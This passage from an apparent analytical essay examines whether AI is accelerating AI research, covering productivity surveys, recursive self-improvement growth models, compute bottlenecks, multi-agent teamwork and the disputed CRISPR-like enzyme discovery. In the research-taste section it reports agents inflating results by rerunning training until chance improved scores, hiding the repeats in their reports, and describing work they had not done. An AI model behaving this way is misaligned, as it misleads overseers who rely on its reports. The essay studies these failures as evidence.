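Surveys usually err in the other direction. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls in October 2026 that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic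 survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI assistance in exchange for every technical employee being able to do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post calls it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

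Survey respondents may instead be thinking of how much more they produce with AI. If AI can make a chart in one minute instead of thirty, a researcher may make thirty charts where one used to be enough. Most of the extra charts are worth little, and she would never have spent fifteen hours making all thirty by hand.

Counting code avoids relying on opinions but has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Nobody claims that engineers are finishing eight times as many projects, so they must be writing code for things they used to do without, or using more lines for the same job.

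Quality is another concern. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass a popular coding benchmark's tests when those fixes are written by recent agents.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR thinks the eightfold figure is still quite informative. He argues that if each line of code is as useful and concise as before, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about the code is doubtful, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

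Suppose, though, that AI really did make people eight times as fast at coding. The effect on their work as a whole would depend on how much of it is coding. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

With half the work eight times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or only 1.8.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 8 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
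|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Four fifths | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5 |

Staff could therefore be right that AI makes them 12 times as fast at the tasks they give it. But if those tasks make up half of their work, their work as a whole would go less than twice as fast. Speeding up coding further would change little, while extending the same help to four fifths of the work would roughly double the overall speedup.

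Experiments still take time to run, so if AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, it is probably already speeding up well over half of the staff's work or helping them choose much better experiments.

### Data that would settle it

Anthropic could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing how much computing power its methods needed each quarter to train a model to a fixed level of ability. METR has seen historical efficiency data that the public has not. Faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup, so most of the speedup should appear as improved efficiency. A single jump in efficiency at Mythos would favour Ord's explanation, while sustained improvement at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025 would favour METR's.

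That would still not show how much AI contributed. To measure this, a company could give its newest internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others, keep each team's share of the chips the same, and have colleagues grade the results without knowing which teams had used the model. The experiment would measure the benefit of the new model over the previous one, including any benefit from choosing better experiments. Repeating it with later models would show whether the benefit was growing.

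Comparable figures would help too. Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has not released data on real tasks that is as detailed as OpenAI's. OpenAI could publish how much computing power went into each model on its loss curve, so that outsiders could separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger training runs. Both companies have shown some willingness to help, since McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures.

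A cruder test only needs Anthropic to keep publishing its AECI scores. Between October 2026 and October 2027, the company's best score should rise by about 15 points at the old pace, 21 points at Ord's pace and 29 points if the recent trend continues.

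## Will faster research feed on itself or run into limits?

A company that works twice as fast reaches each milestone in half the time. This brings the dates forward but does not by itself make research keep speeding up. Forecasts that superintelligence will follow soon after the first Superhuman AI Researcher depend on each improvement in AI speeding up the search for the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it.

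### A simple growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A rose about 2.5 times a year. They start from a fuller version of the growth equation common in AI forecasting, which the economist Charles Jones devised for technology in general:

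growth rate of A = k × L^λ / A^β

L is research effort, and λ measures the return to extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, but λ is usually lower because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. β is again how fast ideas get harder to find, and k covers everything else, including the supply of chips.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, L rises with A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. If L rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

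growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table uses illustrative values to show two cases, both with β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.11 times |
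| Third doubling | 5.2 months | 7.4 months |
| Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 45 months | 100 months |
| In the long run | Infinite after 7.5 years | Ever slower growth |

An infinite result means only that the equation no longer describes anything real. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic and point out that in finite systems, frictions normally slow it long before the infinite point, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where on the curve those frictions would start to slow AI research.

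"Runaway" growth need not be fast, either. With λ = 0.6, a thousandfold gain takes 45 months, compared with 60 months if every doubling took six. With λ = 1, it would take 20 months. In the fading case, a thousandfold gain still takes only a little over eight years, which could be enough to transform the world.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In this model, however, progress will still slow down if λ is below β, even if machines do all the research.

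### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to measure. Over a period of steady progress, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and research effort both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the border between the two cases.

They then drop the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A, since better software produces more capable researchers as well as more of them. Instead, better software raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a higher score increases research effort. Tripling A raises the score by about seven points. With the ratio of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15%, which means research effort would have to double about every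 five points.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with what Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Even if AI made research four times as productive over those 16 points, which is very likely an overestimate, each point raised productivity by only 9%. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for the same period, a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity, is equivalent to only 3% a point. Neither gain was large enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

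The threshold is much less certain than it looks in the comparison, because it depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate, and putting each into their condition gives the following results.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a 9% gain would already exceed the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is rising that quickly, the same progress implies a lower return on effort and a higher threshold.

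The gain per point has probably also been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points understates the gain from the latest points. These figures are equally consistent with a loop that was too weak in September but will be strong enough next year and with one that runs into a shortage first.

### Computing power for experiments

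A shortage of chips is the most obvious limit. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, they would face a very long queue to run experiments. Whether this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however much labour is added.

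Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software would run away in each case, with the supply of chips fixed. In the symbols used above, their conditions are:

| Labour and computing power | Growth runs away if |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| In between (σ = 1) | λ × labour's share of research spending > β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

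The condition in the middle row is hard to meet. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth runs away only if labour makes up more than five sixths of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. In the bottom row, a runaway requires a negative β, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies shifted their spending heavily towards it. That suggests the two are substitutes, with σ at about 2.6. But the models were also growing, so an experiment close to the size of the best current model became more expensive relative to a researcher. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments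 instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ was −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding more of these large experiments.

The two answers differ greatly, and we cannot tell from the data which is right. The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed.

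Rougher estimates fall between the extremes. In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt's 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress. If progress varies as a power of labour, Todd's figures imply an exponent of 0.39 and Anthropic's imply one below 0.5. Either exponent would make growth fade in the example with β = 0.5, though the true β might be lower.

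One reply from people who expect a runaway is that better researchers can learn more from small experiments by extrapolating from the results. Whitfill and Wu accept this, but add that a fixed skill at extrapolating doesn't change their conditions, so AI would have to keep getting better at it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move into research that needs fewer chips. METR also found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic.

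The supply of chips is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is rising 3.3-fold a year. Revenue from better AI pays for more capacity, which creates a second feedback loop through the economy. This loop is slower because it requires building factories, data centres and power stations. If labour and computing power are complements, AI research after full automation would therefore advance at roughly the pace of construction. That pace is rapid at present, but too slow to take AI from human level to superintelligence in a few months.

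### Training time and data

An improvement to how models learn does not help research until someone trains a model that uses it. If a full training run takes three months, software that depends on new runs cannot double faster than that. In the case with λ = 0.6, doubling times would fall to three months only after A had risen a thousandfold, but with λ = 1 they would do so after only two doublings. Training time is therefore mainly a problem for the fastest forecasts.

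Companies can also work around the time that training runs take. Better software reaches the same standard with less computing, so runs can be shorter. Developers can continue training an existing model instead of starting again, and some improvements, such as running the same model faster, need no training.

A shortage of computing power for the training runs themselves may be more serious. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best new methods therefore help only in larger runs. In the extreme case, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms that the company couldn't benefit from until it bought more chips.

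Data could limit progress in a similar way. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. It seems a company can gain only once from cleaning up its pretraining text. Tasks for later training are easier to produce in large numbers, and AI could help design them, so Cunningham and colleagues consider this part of the work suitable for automation. They also cite Epoch AI research suggesting that most algorithmic advances let models learn more from the same data.

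The shortage is likely to be worst for skills where results are slow to arrive. A program can mark a million coding exercises overnight, but finding out whether a business strategy worked takes much longer. AI could therefore improve very quickly at the skills used to make AI and much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The acceleration could still spread to other skills, for example if the narrow AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

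### Research taste

If people have to do some of the research, they limit the speed of the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit for a company with unlimited computing power. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and s measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, then

maximum research capacity = human labour / (1 − α)^(1/(1−s))

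If tasks cannot substitute for one another (s = 0), automating 90% of them can raise capacity at most tenfold, and automating 99% at most a hundredfold. With partial substitution (s = 0.5), the limits are a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. Capacity therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks to be automated, which are usually expected to be those requiring research taste. The AI Futures Project expects taste to drive any intelligence explosion.

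Three recent trials tested AI on research without a known answer. In Epoch AI's trial, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a training method. Their methods were compared with one from a recent paper, which has a model teach itself from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper, and each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training, and it seems to have borrowed from older techniques. Fable's method did not improve performance.

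Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their written reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's report omitted the repeats, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the paper in their training data, so their results don't show whether they would have invented the method themselves. They did better but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the human technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that AI still has difficulty both having ideas and carrying them out.

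In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers graded the results. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The graders rejected both of the agent's papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

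The agents' initial ideas were good and closely resembled what the human researchers had chosen to do. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded from the poor results that the ideas were wrong, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Their papers fell short in dozens of rounds of automated review, and they responded by adding caveats. They finished early, with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

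The largest of the three trials covered other sciences. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for follow-up projects they would consider worth publishing, 15 in total. Nine agents attempted each project with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, while six of the nine agents never passed it.

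These results show that the agents of summer 2026 could not replace a good researcher, but they are weaker evidence of how far agents are from doing so. None of the trials gave human researchers the same task and budget. Epoch AI compared the models with a human result good enough to publish, and most researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time would not produce one either. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the judge and failed any paper that missed a single condition. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Several members of that team were already known as sceptics about rapid self-improvement. They acknowledged this and recruited collaborators who disagreed with them.

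Some evidence also suggests that AI's research taste is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But choosing the better of two next steps is easier than noticing on the fourth day of a project that it needs to start again, which the agents failed to do. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 extrapolates measures that are closer to choosing next steps than to recognizing when to start again.

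AI research might also advance without much of this judgement, by improving whatever a program can score. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would be enough for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues explain why progress might speed up only briefly. If training has two equally costly parts and AI can improve only one of them, making that part a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost by just under half and leaves almost nothing more to gain. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

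*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Shetty, contrasts two kinds of improvement. An AI system made a piece of chip code used in biology over 15% faster than the best human versions, and the experts who set the task said its strategy was like theirs but better executed. Human researchers invented Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training that cut the time for a standard exercise by 21%. The gains are similar in size, but a new training method can lead to others, while well-tuned code has little left to improve. AI's recent mathematical proofs suggest that it can also produce deep ideas, at least where it can check them.

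### Deliberate slowing

People could also choose to slow this feedback loop. In July 2026, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as thezvi reported in *AI #179 Part 1*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei signed it, and in September he separately called for slowing down.

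On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

In the growth model, a rule that halves the pace of research halves k, so every doubling takes twice as long. The case with λ = 0.6 would then need 90 months for a thousandfold gain instead of 45, but each doubling would still be shorter than the last. A limit of the kind OpenAI proposes instead stops A from rising until the company has met the conditions. If three such limits each took six months to clear, they would add 18 months to a forecast, however fast the research could have gone.

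Neither the letter nor OpenAI's proposal is binding, so forecasters can only guess how likely a slowdown is. Local politics already slows AI development, but to a lesser degree. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opposition from residents got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### Observations that would tell them apart

The most direct test is to time successive doublings of software efficiency, but it will be slow, and other evidence might come sooner. In the two cases worked out above, the third doubling takes 5.2 or 7.4 months and finishes 17 to 20 months after the start. Current estimates of the yearly gain range from 2.5-fold to tenfold, so outsiders could easily miss the difference between 5.2 and 7.4 months. They could also mistake a surge in spending on chips for self-sustaining growth.

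| What to measure | If growth is running away | If it is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Research gain from each new ECI point | Rises past roughly 15% and stays there | Levels off below that, or falls back |
| Extra progress from doubling researchers but not chips | Large | Small |
| Parts of AI development that improve fastest | New architectures and learning methods as well as code | Mainly code and other things that are quick to test |
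| Results of trials like Epoch AI's, using new papers | Match the human method | Improve on easy parts and stall on judgement |

AI companies could fill in much of the table without revealing their methods. For the second row, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents, and how quickly software efficiency is improving.

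In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking the number of researchers and how they spend their time. If a company's research kept accelerating while its researchers did less and less of the work, people would evidently not be the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Tasks whose ratings stay low from one model to the next are the most likely bottlenecks.

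The price of computing power is the only indicator anyone can watch. Todd noted that the cost of renting AI chips had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but rose 30% in four months in early 2026. An Nvidia H100 cost about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten agents. If those agents could do the work of skilled staff, companies would pay far more than that for the chip. Customer demand for AI can also raise the price, so a rise would be hard to interpret by itself. But if the price kept falling while companies reported ever larger gains from automated research, that would be a good reason to doubt the reports.

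## Do many agents working together achieve more than one?

A company that can run a million copies of a capable model needs to know whether a thousand of them working together can do something that one cannot, or can only do the same work sooner. Experiments have found both large gains and large losses from teamwork, depending on the task, how similar the agents are, and what researchers compare the team with.

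### A fair comparison

Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds make at least ten calls to the model, whereas one agent answering the question makes one. If the team does better, the improvement may come from the discussion or from the extra calls. A simpler way to use extra calls is to ask the model the same question five times and take the most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of agent teams to separate the two effects. One of these studies, by Choi and colleagues, allows an especially clean comparison, averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs.

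| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 74.7% |
| Debate between five agents | 71.5% |

Choosing the most common of the five agents' initial answers would have been more accurate than having them debate and would have used less computation, although debate looks useful compared with a single answer. Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a repeated-sampling result. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could sample repeatedly. On average, teams were about four percentage points less accurate than single models that could sample repeatedly or had a similar budget.

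Discussion can lower accuracy because agents talk one another out of right answers as well as wrong ones. Let p be the share of agents who are right, g the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. Then

change in accuracy per round = (1 − p) × g − p × b

If g and b stay constant, accuracy moves towards g / (g + b). With g at 30% and b at 15%, that is 67%, so a group that starts at 50% will improve and one that starts at 80% will get worse.

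When every agent has read the same material, discussion cannot add information, though it does give them more time to think. A team has more to gain when each member knows something the others do not, as researchers running different experiments would. Current agents often fail to use this advantage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents had favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36%. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. Human groups have the same weakness, because discussion tends to focus on what everyone already knows.

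### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiment. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. In the other three, they took direction from an orchestrator, talked as equals, or did both. Each team had the same tools and the same total turn limit as a single agent, so each member got fewer turns than an agent working alone.

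| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing real software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%. Performance on financial analysis improved because the task divides naturally. One agent could study regulatory news, another a company's filings and a third its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already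 see.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, teams will become less useful for today's work as models improve, although companies could give them harder work. The threshold is uncertain, since only one of the six task sets showed a large gain. The teams had no more than four agents, and two of the task sets had only 20 problems. The formula behind the threshold explained about 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back to test it.

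Fixing the total budget is the right way to test whether organisation itself helps. It is less relevant to a company with spare chips that wants to finish sooner, because that company would add agents without giving each one less time.

A smaller test also found little benefit from dividing the work into roles. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks. The team succeeded on 76.9% of them and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team made 1.8 times as many calls. An automatic search for better instructions improved the executor's instructions but left the planner's and critic's blank. All three roles used the same model with 7 billion parameters, which may have been too weak to play them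 differently.

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes how researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute tried to let agents divide the work among themselves through a market, instead of assigning them roles. Agents bid virtual money for the chance to take the next step. Those that helped complete the task earned money, while those that repeatedly got in the way lost it and could drop out.

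A group of specialised agents running Llama 3.1 solved 15.9% of a set of mathematics problems at first and 57% after practising, while a single agent running the same model solved 51.9%. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market in which the agents worked, such as its auction, so the market's rules mattered as well as the number of agents. But the group's final lead was only about five percentage points, and the researchers have not yet compared the two using equal amounts of computation.

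### When agents search in parallel

Anthropic found a larger advantage when it had 45 coordinated copies of Claude Mythos Preview look for flaws in software. The coordinated copies found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million.

However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside it. If only flaws in the core code are counted, the coordinated agents found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Much of the coordinated agents' advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to search. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both methods would find more than using either alone.

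Coordination was much harder when the agents' work had to fit together. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Every game was bad, and neither assigning roles nor appointing a chief executive made much difference. Teams of 80 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 sets of changes but rarely merged them into the shared program. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 often worked on other agents' files and still merged most changes. Newer models are evidently getting better at combining their work, but they still lack the taste to make a good game.

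### The 950 agents and the enzyme

The best-known achievement of a large group of agents is also a search. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude had found a system in viral DNA whose repeated sequences resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's scientists had asked the agents to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

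Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. They examined more than 200,000 enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote detailed reports on the best 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats next to the gene for one enzyme, counted them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. People did the laboratory work, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

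Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that the agents worked in parallel. The main benefit of having 950 of them was therefore speed, since one agent at the same pace would have needed about 2.3 years. The speed is valuable, but it is weaker evidence that agents can combine their ideas to achieve something none could alone.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the finding was independent. He says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and identified the repeats more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper with Claude. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained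 Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says the more likely explanation is that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and did not describe their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six scientists behind the work are senior molecular biologists.

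On the other side, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in Anthropic's technical paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the unusual repeats while it examined the DNA directly. This is consistent with Claude noticing the repeats for itself, although a model that had learned about them in training might also have spotted them more readily. Mestre's team appears to have found the system first, since another scientist told reporters that he had discussed it with Mestre for years. But the agents could have rediscovered it independently, which would still show ability. Publishing the prompts and full transcripts would help outsiders judge how much people guided the search.

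### Copies that make the same mistakes

In a parallel search, one success is enough. When agents have to agree on an answer, it matters whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and err independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If fifteen agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time. But if they are identical copies that all err on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time however many there are. When the copies all give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, a majority vote of five is right 77% of the time, and no number of copies can exceed 85%.

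*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the average of many agents' results still varies when their errors are correlated. It follows that n agents are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of agents is worth more than two independent ones.

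The measured correlations are sometimes even higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from one model were typically worth 1.08 independent estimates. Thirty from different models were worth 1.65, so mixing models helped only a little.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem among 15 models taking a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyzed a larger dataset of 174,384 votes by 28 models and also concluded that shared errors limit how accurate a majority can become. Adjusting the number of votes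 needed for approval to the severity of each kind of mistake reduced losses by about 16%.

Many of these questions test knowledge, and asking a model again will not help if it never learned the fact. Random errors matter more in other kinds of work. In the study by Choi and colleagues, voting raised accuracy from 67% to 75%, more than half of the improvement that five independent voters would bring on yes-or-no questions.

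Using many agents helps far more when there is a reliable way to check their answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but a vote could not identify which one. If a program can test each answer, as with a formal proof, five independent agents that each succeed 70% of the time will all fail only 0.2% of the time. Even an agent with a 1% chance of success would probably succeed at least once in 300 independent attempts. But no number of attempts will be enough if every copy lacks the same necessary idea.

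Copies also tend to have the same ideas. In one of Anthropic's trials, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. A thousand copies looking for research directions might therefore explore far fewer than a thousand directions. An orchestrator can assign each copy a different one, but it has to generate them first.

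### The cost of talking and handing over work

If every agent can talk to every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible conversations. That is 28 for eight agents, 496 for 32, and nearly half a million for a thousand. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents develop web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which Wu and colleagues treat as the most efficient size. But larger teams used more tokens in total for the same job. This part of the study measured only token use, so it cannot show whether the larger teams produced better software.

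A central coordinator needs only one link to each worker. Wu and colleagues organised agents with specialised roles this way, and found that quality and token use were similar to those of other systems but the work took longer. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance.

Each handover can also lose information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) summarises the theoretical dispute. One argument is that a single agent that sees everything should do better than agents that read one another's summaries, given the same reasoning budget, because it has more information. The other is that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. One system has completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. Both arguments can be right, because a long task fills an agent's working text with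 old material that can make its next step less reliable.

Errors accumulate along a chain of agents as they do in one agent's long job, so if ten agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, the final result is right about 60% of the time. A reviewer that catches four fifths of the errors at each step raises this to 90%, but one that catches only a fifth, perhaps because it is a copy of the worker, raises it to 66%. To have a 90% chance of finishing a million steps, a system must make no more than about one uncorrected error per ten million steps. The million-step result shows that this is possible when the steps are simple enough, but most research does not divide into such steps.

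Kim and colleagues sort team failures into three groups, using a list of 14 failure modes compiled by Cemri and colleagues. The task may be badly specified, the agents may misunderstand or work against one another, or the result may not be checked properly. Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failed coordination. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and error amplification did not help predict performance once the researchers accounted for other measures.

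### Whether copies cooperate

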